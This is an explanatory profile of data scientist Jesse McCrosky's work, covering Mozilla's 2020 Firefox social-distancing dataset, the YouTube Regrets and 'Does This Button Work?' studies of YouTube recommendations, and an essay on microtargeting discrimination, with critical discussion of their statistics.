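# Jesse McCrosky: career in data science from Mozilla to Thoughtworks

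## Statistics and Firefox data work, up to 2020

Jesse McCrosky is a data scientist who has worked with data and statistics since 2009, for Statistics Canada, Google and Mozilla among others. They co-wrote two large studies of YouTube's recommendations, published in 2021 and 2022, and worked on a 2023 report about transparency in artificial intelligence. Mozilla Foundation's author page, *Jesse McCrosky*, lists all three. Companies such as Google hold detailed records of how people use their products, while regulators, researchers and users mostly lack them. The career is of interest because McCrosky has worked inside such companies and has also helped run studies from outside them, using data that volunteers donated.

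### Recommender systems and the two Mozillas

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user, usually by predicting what the user will watch or click. On a large video site, the software typically first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred, using the user's history and the behaviour of people with similar histories. A model then scores each remaining video, and the site shows the ones with the highest scores. What the user does next becomes training data for a later version of the model.

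The scores depend on the optimisation metric, the measurable quantity, such as watch time, that engineers design the system to increase. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of clicking on a short clip and would watch two minutes of it, and a 20% chance of clicking on a documentary and would watch fifteen minutes of it. A system that maximises clicks would put the clip first, while one that maximises watch time would put the documentary first, because it yields an average of 3 minutes, compared with 1.2 for the clip. Neither metric measures whether the user was glad to have watched, a gap that McCrosky's later YouTube research tried to examine.

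"Mozilla" can mean either of two organisations, and McCrosky's work involved both. The Mozilla Corporation makes the Firefox web browser. The Mozilla Foundation is the non-profit that owns the Corporation and runs research and advocacy. Each has its own board. Mozilla (2020) reported that the Corporation's 2019 revenue from royalties, subscriptions and advertising was $465 million, excluding a one-off legal settlement. Most of the Corporation's revenue came from deals with search engines, including Google. The Foundation received about $15.9 million from the Corporation that year under a trademark licence, and raised another $11.7 million from donations and grants. The Foundation later published research critical of YouTube, whose owner, Google, helped to fund Mozilla through its search deal.

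### Education and early employment

McCrosky's published biographies give little detail. Thoughtworks' *Jesse McCrosky*, a profile from the consultancy they later joined, dates the start of their work with data to 2009 and names Mozilla, Google and Statistics Canada, Canada's national statistical office, without dates or job titles. AI4Media's *Jesse McCrosky*, an expert listing from a European network on AI and the media, and the speaker page of CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, have nearly the same sentence. Because the three pages share wording, they probably come from one biography, and their agreement adds little independent confirmation. They do not establish in what order McCrosky held the jobs, or for how long. The biographies also name no university or degree, and no thesis, CV or personal site has been found that provides this information.

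The biographies also don't specify whether the Mozilla Corporation or the Mozilla Foundation employed McCrosky before the YouTube research. It was probably the Corporation, since Firefox is its product and code under McCrosky's user name was in one of Mozilla's own software repositories. That code is part of McCrosky's best documented Firefox work, a dataset that Mozilla released on 30 March 2020.

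### The Firefox dataset of March 2020

In the first weeks of the covid-19 pandemic, Mozilla's data scientists noticed that more people were using Firefox on desktop computers. Mozilla's *Opening data to understand social distancing* (2020) gave the example of France, where daily use rose clearly above its normal range from 16 March, the day before the national lockdown began. Mozilla thought the rise might reflect social distancing and offered the data to researchers. It suggested they could use the data to gauge how far people were following the rules, or to compare changes in browser use with later changes in the growth of the disease.

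The announcement names no author, but MIDAS, a catalogue of data for infectious disease research, lists McCrosky as the dataset's creator. The announcement also links to code in a folder called "jmccrosky/anomdtct", which supports the attribution. It is unclear how many colleagues worked on the release, or on which parts.

Mozilla published how far Firefox use in each place deviated from a forecast, rather than the number of users. The forecast estimated what use would have been if everything had stayed normal after 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a global emergency. Even without an epidemic, people browse differently on weekends and public holidays, and a browser's user base grows or shrinks over the years, so a user count alone would not show researchers whether use on a given day was unusual. Publishing a ratio also kept the number of users in each city private,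 though Mozilla did not give this as a reason.

The forecasts came from Prophet, a free forecasting library that Facebook developed. Its underlying model, as Seldon's *Time-series outlier detection using Prophet on weather data* describes it, combines a trend with seasonal patterns and holiday effects. In simplified form:

expected use on a given day = trend + seasonal pattern + holiday effect

The library estimates each part from past data and forecasts their sum with an uncertainty interval. An analyst can then treat any observation outside the interval as an outlier. Nobody had time to study each place by hand, so Mozilla ran the model with the same settings across more than a thousand countries and cities, and credited Prophet's robustness for making that possible so quickly. The library also didn't require sharing data with Facebook, which mattered to Mozilla because it promotes its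 browser as protecting privacy.

Mozilla acknowledged that uniform settings would make the forecast wrong in some places, where a deviation would reflect a bad model rather than a change in behaviour. For instance, a town whose university term starts in February might show a jump every year. If the model had not learned that pattern, the table would mark the students' return as an anomaly.

### How to read the two measures

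Each row of the table gave a date, a place, a usage metric and two measures of deviation. The simpler one is a proportion of actual use:

deviation = (actual - forecast) / actual

Suppose Prophet forecasts 100,000 users in a city for a certain day and the actual number is 110,000. Mozilla divided the difference by the actual figure rather than the forecast, so the deviation is 10,000 / 110,000, or about 0.09, instead of 0.10. This hardly matters for small changes, but it makes the scale lopsided for large ones. Use at double the forecast gives a deviation of 0.5, while use at half the forecast gives -1. Dividing the deviation by one minus itself gives the change relative to the forecast, so 0.5 becomes 1, a rise of 100 per cent.

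A deviation of 0.09 could be a remarkable event in a place where use is steady and an ordinary day in a place where it swings about. The other measure deals with this by comparing the deviation with the forecast's 80 per cent credible interval, the range in which the model expects the actual value to fall four times out of five. When actual use exceeds the forecast:

relative deviation = (actual - forecast) / (upper bound - forecast)

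When actual use is at or below the forecast, the divisor is the forecast minus the lower bound. A value of 1 is therefore the upper edge of the normal range, and -1 is the lower edge. If the upper bound for the invented city is 104,000, the relative deviation is 10,000 / 4,000, or 2.5, meaning that the surplus is two and a half times the margin for normal variation above the forecast. If use in the city were more erratic and the upper bound were 115,000, the same 110,000 users would give 0.67, which is within the normal range.

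If forecast errors followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce a value of 2.5 or higher on fewer than one day in a thousand. A value just over 1 is far weaker evidence, because an 80 per cent interval leaves out a fifth of ordinary days by design. With a thousand places, about two hundred should fall outside their ranges on any normal date. Mozilla suggested that researchers might disregard values between -1 and 1, or set a stricter threshold, and advised them to look at patterns over time before linking a deviation to social distancing. The French rise continued, which made it more persuasive than any single day's figure.

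### Privacy and the limits of the data

Mozilla published figures only where they combined at least 5,000 users, so that one person's habits could not visibly change a published number. This threshold excluded smaller towns. Mozilla has applied the same threshold to other public tables, including one on how often Firefox users encounter particular web features. It waived its copyright in the pandemic data as far as the law allowed, so that anyone could copy and reuse the table.

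At first the table covered one usage metric, daily active users of the desktop browser. This number can rise without anybody new installing Firefox, because existing users may open the browser on more days each week. On 1 April Mozilla added the average number of hours each user was active, which helps to separate longer use from more frequent use but does not separate old users from new ones.

Mozilla listed several caveats, the most basic being that Firefox users may differ from the general population of their region. Mozilla also collects usage data, through systems it calls Telemetry, only from people who leave data reporting switched on, as OONI's *Investigating Internet shutdowns through Mozilla telemetry* points out. A forecast based on past Firefox use partly corrects for this because it compares each place's users with their own history. It cannot show whether people who use other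 browsers, or mostly use phones, changed their habits by the same amount.

Location was a harder problem, because the pandemic made people move. Mozilla inferred users' locations from their internet addresses, using databases that contain errors, and users who connect through a VPN or proxy can appear to be somewhere else. Updates to those databases also created false anomalies, in which a block of users seemed to move from one city to another overnight. Mozilla therefore assigned each browser profile to its most recent location for the whole period, which removed the false moves but also hid real ones. For example, a student who left Paris for Brittany in March would count as a Breton user in January as well. This affects city-level figures more than national ones, since most such moves are within a country.

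Browser use, even if measured accurately, could have risen for several reasons. Mozilla suggested online education and heavier reading of news about the virus, and said it had not investigated explanations other than social distancing. Some of these causes are hard to separate because they result from people staying at home. When a school closes, its pupils study on computers whether or not their parents keep away from other people. Mozilla proposed using the data to measure how well people followed the rules. That would have required checking the data against a closer measure of physical movement, such as travel records, but the announcement included no such comparison.

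Researchers probably did not take up the offer, since no published study is known to have used the table. The project evidently continued well beyond its launch, as MIDAS catalogued the data as running from 31 January to 31 December 2020. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which monitors internet censorship, worked with a team that tracks internet outages to test whether another set of Firefox data could reveal government shutdowns in Myanmar, Uganda, Belarus and Iran. In Uganda, Firefox reports stopped completely on the evening of 13 January 2021 and resumed on the morning of 18 January, and independent measurements of the country's network showed a break at nearly the same times. OONI's question was easier to answer because a national shutdown leaves a gap in the data that needs little statistical interpretation, and OONI had other records to check against. McCrosky has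 no documented role in that study.

### Other traces of the Firefox work

A Mozilla repository for forecasting contained a job called "anomdtct", the same name as McCrosky's folder, and another that predicted the company's key performance indicators. In *Archive mozilla/forecasting repo*, a ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, Klukas reported that neither job was still in production and proposed closing the repository. The repository's description, *Forecasting models, development, evaluation, and validation*, dates the closure to January 2022. The ticket does not name McCrosky, so it is uncertain whether they also worked on the forecasts of business indicators. No talk or paper by McCrosky about the Firefox work has turned up, so it is also unclear what else they did there.

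In April 2026 Mozilla still listed the pandemic table among its public datasets, under the name "Deviations", but had never replaced the placeholder text in its description. The list has the same placeholder for a table called "Regrets Reporter Study", named after RegretsReporter, a browser extension that volunteers used to send Mozilla data about their YouTube recommendations.

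## Research on YouTube and microtargeting, 2020 to 2021

At Mozilla, McCrosky designed metrics to guide product development, and on a personal blog, *Wrong, but useful*, they described how such metrics could do harm. The post closest to the later YouTube research is *Unintended Consequences*, which is undated but appears between posts from late 2018 and early 2020. A company tests a product change by showing it to some users and comparing a metric, such as time spent in the app, between them and other users. McCrosky described a recommender system as continuously running such experiments. If harmful videos hold people's attention, the system will recommend more of them, although nobody intended it to.

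As evidence, McCrosky pointed out that YouTube's search results seemed to contain less harmful material than its recommendations. Search results are chosen to match a query, while recommendations made without one are chosen to keep the user watching. But people who type a query have also ruled out most subjects they don't want to see, and that alone could explain the difference. McCrosky accepted that only the companies had the data to settle the question.

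In *The Spread of Harmful Content Online*, Ivanov summarised an interview with McCrosky, then a senior data scientist at Mozilla, for the crowdsourcing company HeroX. It probably dates from about 2019. McCrosky called the link between optimisation and harmful content "only a hypothesis". Asked what task they would give a crowd of a million people, McCrosky said they would first ask for a natural experiment or a way of collecting data that could test the hypothesis.

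Mozilla began collecting data of this kind in July 2020. No public account explains how McCrosky joined the project. The Mozilla Foundation's author page describes McCrosky as an "independent researcher and data scientist" working with its Open Source Research and Investigations team. The page lists work up to 2023, so the description may not fit 2020. Mozilla disclosed only that everyone who handled the data was either an employee or a contracted researcher.

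Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) credits McCrosky and Brandi Geurkink as the writers and lists five contributing authors. Geurkink, Mozilla's senior manager of advocacy, had written for its YouTube campaign since 2019 and spoke publicly for the study. MediaPost's *YouTube Recommendation Algorithm Violates Its Own Policies, Research Finds* credits Geurkink with leading the research. McCrosky was the data scientist of the pair and probably did or directed the statistical analysis, though the credits do not show who did what. Fred Wollsén built the software, and Reset Tech paid for the project.

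### How RegretsReporter worked

The campaign had started in 2019 with a public call for stories about YouTube, and Mozilla published 28 of them. Readers could not tell from the stories how common such experiences were, because nobody knew how many videos the storytellers had watched without regret. RegretsReporter, an extension for Firefox and Chrome, supplied that number.

A volunteer who regretted watching a video clicked the extension's icon and filled in a form. Mozilla received the video's title, link and view count, and a record of whether the volunteer had reached it through a recommendation, a search or some other route. The volunteer could add a category, a severity rating, a comment and a "trail" of up to five YouTube pages from the previous five hours. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones, and inferred the country from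 the internet address. McCrosky and Geurkink could then calculate:

regret rate = (reported videos / videos watched) × 10,000

By 31 May 2021, 37,380 people in 190 countries had installed the extension. Of these, 1,662 (about 4%) filed a total of 3,362 reports from 91 countries. The videos that the other volunteers watched without complaint also counted towards the rate.

Many people install an extension and forget it, so McCrosky and Geurkink stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. Of the volunteers who ever filed a report, 91% had done so within 56 days of installing the extension. A shorter limit would have removed more viewing without reports and raised every rate, so comparing the rates is more informative than looking at their absolute levels. They also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, since the next highest total was 65.

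### What the volunteers regretted

Mozilla deliberately let the volunteers decide what counted as a "regret". To find out what they had reported, outside experts spent three months turning YouTube's Community Guidelines, its rules on permitted content, into questions. In June 2021, 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter used them to assess 1,141 reports, about a third of the total. The assistants judged whether each video should be on YouTube, whether YouTube should recommend it and, if either answer was no, which guideline it might break.

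From these judgements, McCrosky and Geurkink estimated that 12.2% of reported videos (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 14.2%) should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. That is about 140 of the videos reviewed. Misinformation, including claims about covid-19, made up about a third of the problems the assistants identified. Other common categories were violent content, hate speech and spam. The assistants were not experts on misinformation or illegal content, and McCrosky and Geurkink described the judgements as subjective.

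In roughly seven cases out of eight, the assistants did not object to the video on either ground. A regret is therefore poor evidence of a broken rule, though it could still be justified. One volunteer, who mainly watched videos about wilderness survival, complained of constant recommendations for extreme right-wing channels, a pattern that a reviewer cannot see by judging one video at a time. When Mozilla (2021) announced the study, it described YouTube as recommending disturbing videos that "often violate the platform's very own content policies", which is hard to reconcile with the 12.2% figure.

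YouTube had removed 189 of the recommended videos by 1 June 2021, about 9% by Mozilla's count. They had a total of 160 million views by the time volunteers reported them. Some removals followed breaches of the guidelines, but others followed copyright claims or the uploader's own decision, and in nearly 40% of cases YouTube gave no reason.

### Did recommendations cause the regrets?

Recommendations had led volunteers to 71% of the videos they reported. Mozilla emphasized this figure, but it is weak evidence by itself. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, objected that recommendations account for most of the time people spend watching YouTube, so they would account for most regrets even if recommended videos were no worse than others (Tubefilter, 2021). A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of watch time.

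The regret rates avoid this problem because they divide by the number of videos watched. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 through searches. The rate for recommendations is therefore about 45% higher, though the report gives 40%. The absolute difference is small. Someone who watched ten recommended videos a day would report one about every 72 days, compared with about every 104 days for someone who watched ten search results a day.

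McCrosky had made this comparison informally on the blog. The study added numbers, but the same difficulty remains. People choose what they search for, and they may be slower to complain about a video they went looking for. Volunteers had also joined a campaign about YouTube's recommendations, which probably made them more alert to bad ones. To measure the recommender's own effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different recommendations. The 2021 study had no such comparison group, though Mozilla's next YouTube study, in 2022, was a randomised experiment. McCrosky and Geurkink acknowledged the bias in who volunteered and what volunteers reported, and wrote that observational data could establish what was happening but not why. Geurkink went further in the press release, saying that YouTube's algorithm "is designed in a way that harms and misinforms people".

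When volunteers had shared a record of the videos they watched before a regretted recommendation, the assistants judged the recommendation completely unrelated to those videos in 43.3% of cases. One volunteer went from an Art Garfunkel song to a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. However, the records covered five hours at most, while YouTube can draw on years of viewing, so a recommendation that looked random to the assistants may have been based on the volunteer's older history.

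McCrosky and Geurkink also compared their results with YouTube's estimate that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views go to videos that break its rules. They were somewhat reassured that their rate, 13.9 per 10,000, was no higher. But most regretted videos broke no rule that the assistants could identify. If 12.2% of the recommended regrets were unsuitable, volunteers reported fewer than two such videos per 10,000, about a tenth of YouTube's figure, so the similarity between 13.9 and YouTube's estimate is probably a coincidence.

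### The difference between countries

Volunteers in countries where English is not the primary language reported videos at a rate about 60% higher than those in English-speaking countries (17.5 versus 11.0 per 10,000 videos). The rate was above 20 in Brazil, Germany and France. The published confidence intervals, 16.8 to 18.3 and 10.4 to 11.7, are too narrow because they are about as wide as they would be if every report were independent, and some volunteers filed dozens. However, the intervals would not overlap even if they were twice as wide, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

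The cause is less clear. Geurkink suggested to MediaPost that YouTube's algorithms were better trained in English, and noted that YouTube had first introduced its measures against borderline content (videos that come close to breaking its rules) in the United States and other English-speaking countries. McCrosky and Geurkink also mentioned cultural differences in how people report videos or use the internet. The study recorded volunteers' locations but not the languages they spoke or watched, so an American watching English videos in Berlin would have counted towards the higher rate.

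Among the videos that the assistants judged unsuitable, 36% of non-English videos were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of English ones. This comparison is based on the language of the video, but it covers only about 140 videos.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube responded on the day of publication, 7 July 2021. It told The Next Web (*YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds*, 2021) that it had made over 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that borderline content from recommendations now made up "significantly below 1%" of consumption. It questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and said it could not check the findings because Mozilla had not shared the full data. It also told CNET that its own surveys showed users were satisfied.

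Mozilla had already been tracking YouTube's responses to outside research in a running list, *Congratulations, YouTube... Now Show Your Work* (2019). In March 2020, YouTube claimed "over 30 different changes" in the past year, and Mozilla complained that it never published data to support such claims. A small percentage can also hide a large amount of viewing, since 1% of the billion hours that people watched each day would be ten million hours.

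YouTube's objection to the definition has some merit, since the volunteers' regrets ranged from hate speech to irritation. Its objection about data applied at least as much to YouTube itself, which held the records that could have shown how often it recommended each video. Mozilla had published its analysis code, though not the full dataset. McCrosky and Geurkink wanted companies to let independent researchers examine the metrics and training data behind their recommendations, and wanted lawmakers to require this. They cited the Digital Services Act, then a proposed EU law on the duties of online platforms, as a step in that direction. They also asked platforms to let users opt out of personalised recommendations and to label user controls with what they do, such as "Block future recommendations from this channel".

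### The microtargeting essay

Two weeks before the YouTube report appeared, the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu published McCrosky's essay *The Inherent Discrimination of Microtargeting* (2021). The essay is mainly about advertising, but McCrosky also counted YouTube's recommendations as microtargeting, because YouTube selects the videos each person is most likely to watch.

McCrosky mentioned having written earlier about how microtargeting amplifies harmful content or draws people into unhealthy use of digital products, but did not link to that writing. Two blog posts, *Unintended Consequences* and *The Problem With Growth Metrics*, match the description, although neither uses the word "microtargeting".

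An online advertisement typically has two layers of targeting. The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as adults in a certain city. The platform then uses machine learning to predict which members of that audience are most likely to click, based on their likes, browsing history and other recorded data, and shows them the advertisement. McCrosky used the term "microtargeting" only for the platform's selection, which can result in an advertisement reaching mostly men even when the advertiser targeted men and women equally.

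McCrosky argued that deleting gender, race and other sensitive characteristics from the data does not solve this, because other data correlated with those characteristics act as proxies. They cited one study in which Facebook likes predicted sexual orientation and political views, and another in which location check-ins predicted gender, age and education.

A platform might learn that people who like a certain page often click on an advertisement, and show it only to them. If 600 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women like the page, the audience is 800 people, of whom 75% are men, though the platform never used gender. It could even out the numbers by showing the advertisement to all 200 women and only 200 of the men, but only if it knew everyone's gender. McCrosky cited research from the University of Arizona to make the same point, that preventing discrimination on a characteristic generally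 requires collecting data about it. Correcting for gender would also leave any imbalance in age, religion or health. McCrosky concluded that microtargeting with rich data will always discriminate, to some extent, on every possible sensitive characteristic.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. If 400 men and 400 women liked the page, the audience would be evenly split. Exact balance is unlikely when a platform uses thousands of signals, but an audience of 401 men and 400 women would also count as discrimination "to some extent", and few people would object to it. A large imbalance arises only if the sensitive characteristic is related to clicking as well as to the data. If men and women are equally likely to click on an advertisement, the model is unlikely to favour either, however easily it could infer their gender.

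Small imbalances can still matter across a large population. In a blog post from about 2020, *Even with free will, we're still in trouble*, McCrosky imagined 50,000 undecided voters as fair coins. If a campaign raises each voter's chance of choosing its party from 50% to 52%, each individual changes little, but the party's chance of winning at least 51% of their votes rises from almost nothing to over 99.99%. The calculation assumes that voters decide independently, so the result would be less certain in practice. Similarly, if a job advertisement reaches a million people and 51% are men instead of 50%, 10,000 fewer women see it.

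Whether targeting harms anyone depends on the advertisement. McCrosky distinguished discrimination in the broad sense of treating people differently, which all targeting does by definition, from harmful discrimination, in which an unjustified distinction denies people equal enjoyment of their rights. In the invented case, 60% of the men and 20% of the women see the advertisement. This hardly matters if it is for a beard trimmer, but if it is for a job, women are a third as likely as men to hear of the vacancy. Targeting can also harm the people it includes, as when an advertisement for a medicine reveals someone's illness to others who use the same computer.

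McCrosky's main example of unfair exclusion fits the argument poorly. It is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. In that case the advertiser, rather than the platform, chooses whom to exclude. *How online ads discriminate*, Kaltheuner's report for the campaign network European Digital Rights, which McCrosky drew on, gives more relevant examples. In one experiment, Google showed advertisements for coaching towards highly paid jobs more often to men than to women. Kaltheuner also explains how exclusion can happen without a proxy. Advertisers compete in auctions, so if most of them bid more to reach women, one that bids equally for both sexes may reach only men.

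European Digital Rights wanted a ban on targeting techniques so opaque that advertisers often cannot avoid discriminating. McCrosky observed that the ban would cover all the dominant systems of the time. The essay called for a move away from microtargeting "as we understand it today", but allowed that it might be beneficial for some kinds of content. That qualification fits the argument better than the essay's title does. The proxy argument is a good reason to reject a platform's claim that its targeting is fair because it ignores race or gender, but showing that a particular use is harmful takes further evidence about who misses the content and what they lose.

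## The move to Thoughtworks and the test of YouTube's controls, 2021 to 2022

At the beginning of 2021, a few months before McCrosky's YouTube report and microtargeting essay appeared, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks bought Fourkind, a smaller firm that combined data science with business strategy. Fourkind's Finnish business became Thoughtworks Finland in January 2022. McCrosky was Head of Sustainability and Social Change and Principal Data Scientist there, but no public source gives the date they joined. The earliest dated record of the job is a press release of 1 November 2022 about Mozilla's second YouTube study, in which Thoughtworks (2022) said it had helped plan the research and specify the data. Data collection began in December 2021, so if McCrosky did that planning as an employee, they had joined by late 2021, when the firm still traded as Fourkind.

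McCrosky continued to work with Mozilla after the move. In a blog post from about mid-2022, Thoughtworks described the study as an engagement in which it was "helping the Mozilla Foundation". The CPDP conference listed McCrosky under the Foundation's name while also giving their job at Thoughtworks, and credited them with leading research for Mozilla's policy and advocacy work.

In *Does This Button Work?*, published on 20 September 2022, McCrosky and his Mozilla co-author, Becca Ricks, tested whether YouTube's user controls, such as "Dislike" and "Not interested", prevent unwanted recommendations. Brandi Geurkink, who had co-written the 2021 report, led the project's design. It is unclear from the credits who did which part of the analysis. Ricks and McCrosky thanked two University of Exeter researchers, Chico Camargo and Ranadheer Malla, for leading it, while Thoughtworks said that its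 Finnish team had analysed the recommendations.

### An experiment on YouTube from outside

In 2021 McCrosky and Geurkink could only observe what YouTube recommended. The new study changed the information YouTube received from its users and measured the effect. Mozilla had already commissioned the design organisation Simply Secure to review the controls. The review found that users could react to a bad recommendation but had few ways to ask for better ones. Before the results of the new study came in, Mozilla wondered whether the controls had no effect, like the buttons at some pedestrian crossings.

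A new version of the RegretsReporter extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video player and recommendation. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups, with equal probability. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the placebo group, it sent nothing. The remaining group saw no button, so the researchers could measure how often people used YouTube's own controls without it.

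The placebo group was necessary because recommendations change even without feedback. Someone who rejects a video about the war in Ukraine in March may see fewer such videos in June because the news has moved on, and a comparison of the two months would wrongly attribute the drop to the button. Placebo participants also rejected videos, but YouTube did not receive their feedback. Their later recommendations therefore show what YouTube would have recommended without it.

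Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar, and compared the rate of such pairs between groups:

share prevented = (placebo rate - group rate) / placebo rate

Suppose 2.0% of later recommendations in the placebo group resemble a rejected video, compared with 1.5% in the "Dislike" group. The dislikes then prevented 0.5 / 2.0, or a quarter, of the bad recommendations.

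The analysis covered 22,722 volunteers between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the report's chapter on methods, shows that only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, and that these volunteers rejected 30,314 in total, about five each. YouTube made nearly 568 million recommendations to all the volunteers, including those who never pressed the button, and the researchers had enough information to analyse 163 million pairs.

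### Teaching a model which videos are alike

Because 163 million pairs were too many to compare by hand, Mozilla hired 24 graduate students at Exeter, for 20 hours each, to judge a sample. Under a written policy, two videos counted as similar if they had, for example, the same subject or political opinion. The students labelled 44,434 pairs, which works out at about 40 seconds per pair. They judged 22% to be bad recommendations and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the rest.

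The researchers used these labels to train a similarity model, which estimates the probability that two videos are alike. Mozilla described two designs. The first used a language model to turn each video's title, description and transcript into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when texts have similar meanings. An image model did the same for the thumbnail. For each pair of videos, the researchers calculated how close the embeddings were for the titles, descriptions, transcripts and thumbnails, and noted whether both videos came from the same channel. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then weighted these five features to estimate the probability. This design did better than guessing, but its accuracy was poor.

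An embedding summarises each text before the two are compared, so it can lose the detail that matters. The second design, the "unified model", used cross-encoders, language models that process both texts together and directly estimate their similarity. One compared titles, another descriptions and a third transcripts. A final layer combined their scores with the same-channel feature, and the team dropped the thumbnails.

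The researchers trained the three cross-encoders and the final layer together, using each error on a pair of videos to adjust them all. Training the cross-encoders separately would have required labels for individual texts, but the students had judged only whole videos, and two similar videos may have quite different titles. The researchers also trained a version without transcripts, since some videos have none.

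When Mozilla released the two versions, it put their accuracy at about 93%, compared with about 77% on the labelled pairs for a model that always answered "not similar". But Mozilla wrote that the models were "not quite accurate enough for analysis of the subtle differences" in the study. Similar pairs are rare among ordinary recommendations, so even a few false alarms distort the comparison. In the invented case above, if the model wrongly marked 1% of dissimilar pairs as similar, the measured rates would be about 3.0% and 2.5%. The control would then seem to prevent 17% of bad recommendations instead of 25%.

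### What the controls prevented

The main comparison between the groups is therefore based on the students' judgements, as a footnote in *Meager and inadequate*, the results chapter of Mozilla's report, confirms. However, an early version of the model chose many of the pairs that the students assessed. The researchers also used the model to estimate how common bad recommendations were overall, which they put at about 2.3% in the placebo group.

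The rates were much higher among the assessed pairs because the selection favoured videos that might be alike. Tubefilter reported a rate of 39% for the placebo group, 35% for both "Dislike" and "Not interested", 28% for removal from the watch history and 22% for "Don't recommend channel". These are shares of video pairs, not of participants as Tubefilter described them. *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's summary page for the public, gives the corresponding shares of bad recommendations prevented as 12% for "Dislike", 11% for "Not interested", 29% for removal from the history and 43% for "Don't recommend channel".

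Mozilla published these percentages without margins of error. The difference between 11% and 12% is too small to rank the two weakest controls, and even their advantage over the placebo is modest. If each group had 4,000 assessed pairs, all independent, the margin of error on a gap of four percentage points would be about two points. Pairs from the same person are not independent, so the real margin would be wider. In the results chapter, Mozilla calls these two controls "marginally effective".

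The way the researchers selected the pairs creates a further uncertainty. In the placebo group, 39 of every 100 assessed pairs were similar. If "Don't recommend channel" removed only similar videos and left the other 61 pairs in place, a rate of 22% would mean that about 17 similar pairs remained out of 78, so the control would have prevented 22 of the 39, or 56%. But the model treated a shared channel as a sign of similarity, so the sample may contain unusually many pairs from one channel, which this control is best at preventing. In that case, 43% would be too high. Mozilla maintained that comparisons between the groups were valid despite the selection. The comparisons are good evidence of which controls worked better, but weaker evidence for Mozilla's statement that even the best one "prevented less than half" of bad recommendations.

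"Don't recommend channel" can also be tested without judging whether videos are similar. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button presses sent this signal. The control therefore prevented roughly three-quarters of these recommendations, but the rest still appeared, even within a week of the request. Some participants may have watched the channel again after finding it through a search, but Ricks and McCrosky doubted that this explained every case.

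This control was also the most effective at reducing similar videos from other channels. All the controls worked somewhat better on the homepage than in the sidebar beside a video, perhaps because YouTube gives the current video more weight when choosing sidebar recommendations. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in every group, including the placebo group.

Overall, when YouTube received no feedback, about 2.3% of recommendations after a rejection resembled the rejected video, or 23 in every 1,000. If the 43% figure holds for all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce this to about 13. That may be a small nuisance if the subject is cryptocurrency, but one participant who had tried to avoid war footage from Ukraine was then recommended a video about dead Russian soldiers.

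### How often people gave feedback, and what they thought of it

YouTube's controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. Participants who had the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When the researchers kept only participants with 50 or fewer submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

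This restriction depends on the behaviour the researchers were measuring, which is usually a weakness. Here it probably excluded more heavy users from the group with the button, so it is unlikely to have created the effect. However, the result may not apply to YouTube's whole audience, because the volunteers had installed an extension made for giving such feedback. Those with the button watched no fewer videos than those without it.

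Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people between December 2021 and April 2022 and interviewed five. According to Mozilla's press release, which Slashdot quoted, 39.3% felt that the controls had not changed their recommendations at all, and 23% reported mixed results. The first finding in Mozilla's *Executive summary*, that people feel the controls make no difference, is too broad for a view held by 39.3% of respondents. Some participants had given up on the controls and, as Engadget reported, watched videos while logged out or through a VPN so that the videos wouldn't affect their recommendations.

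### YouTube's objection

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. 9to5Google reproduced the statement from The Verge.

Ricks and McCrosky had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that one rejection should not necessarily suppress a whole subject, and that people's later viewing might justify some similar recommendations. But they expected these controls to work, because YouTube presents them as the way to manage recommendations and offers no others for that purpose.

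YouTube's objection is strongest for "Dislike" and "Not interested". The volunteers pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending", but YouTube received a milder signal that may have referred only to one video. The experiment therefore tested whether the controls did what the volunteers wanted, which was more than YouTube had promised. The objection does not explain why a channel reappeared after a user had asked YouTube not to recommend it. Avoiding gruesome footage also does not obviously put someone in an echo chamber. YouTube could have let users choose whether to reject a video or its subject.

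The report's claim that YouTube "is not really that interested" in what its users want also goes beyond the evidence. The experiment measured how recommendations responded to feedback and could not reveal the company's motives.

### A test with simulated users

In August 2022, two months after Mozilla's data collection ended, Liu, Wu and Resnick of the University of Michigan tested the same controls with automated accounts. They reported the results in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), which first circulated in 2023. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or the political right, then tried up to 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time. The researchers compared the topic's share of the top ten recommendations before and after these attempts.

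| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

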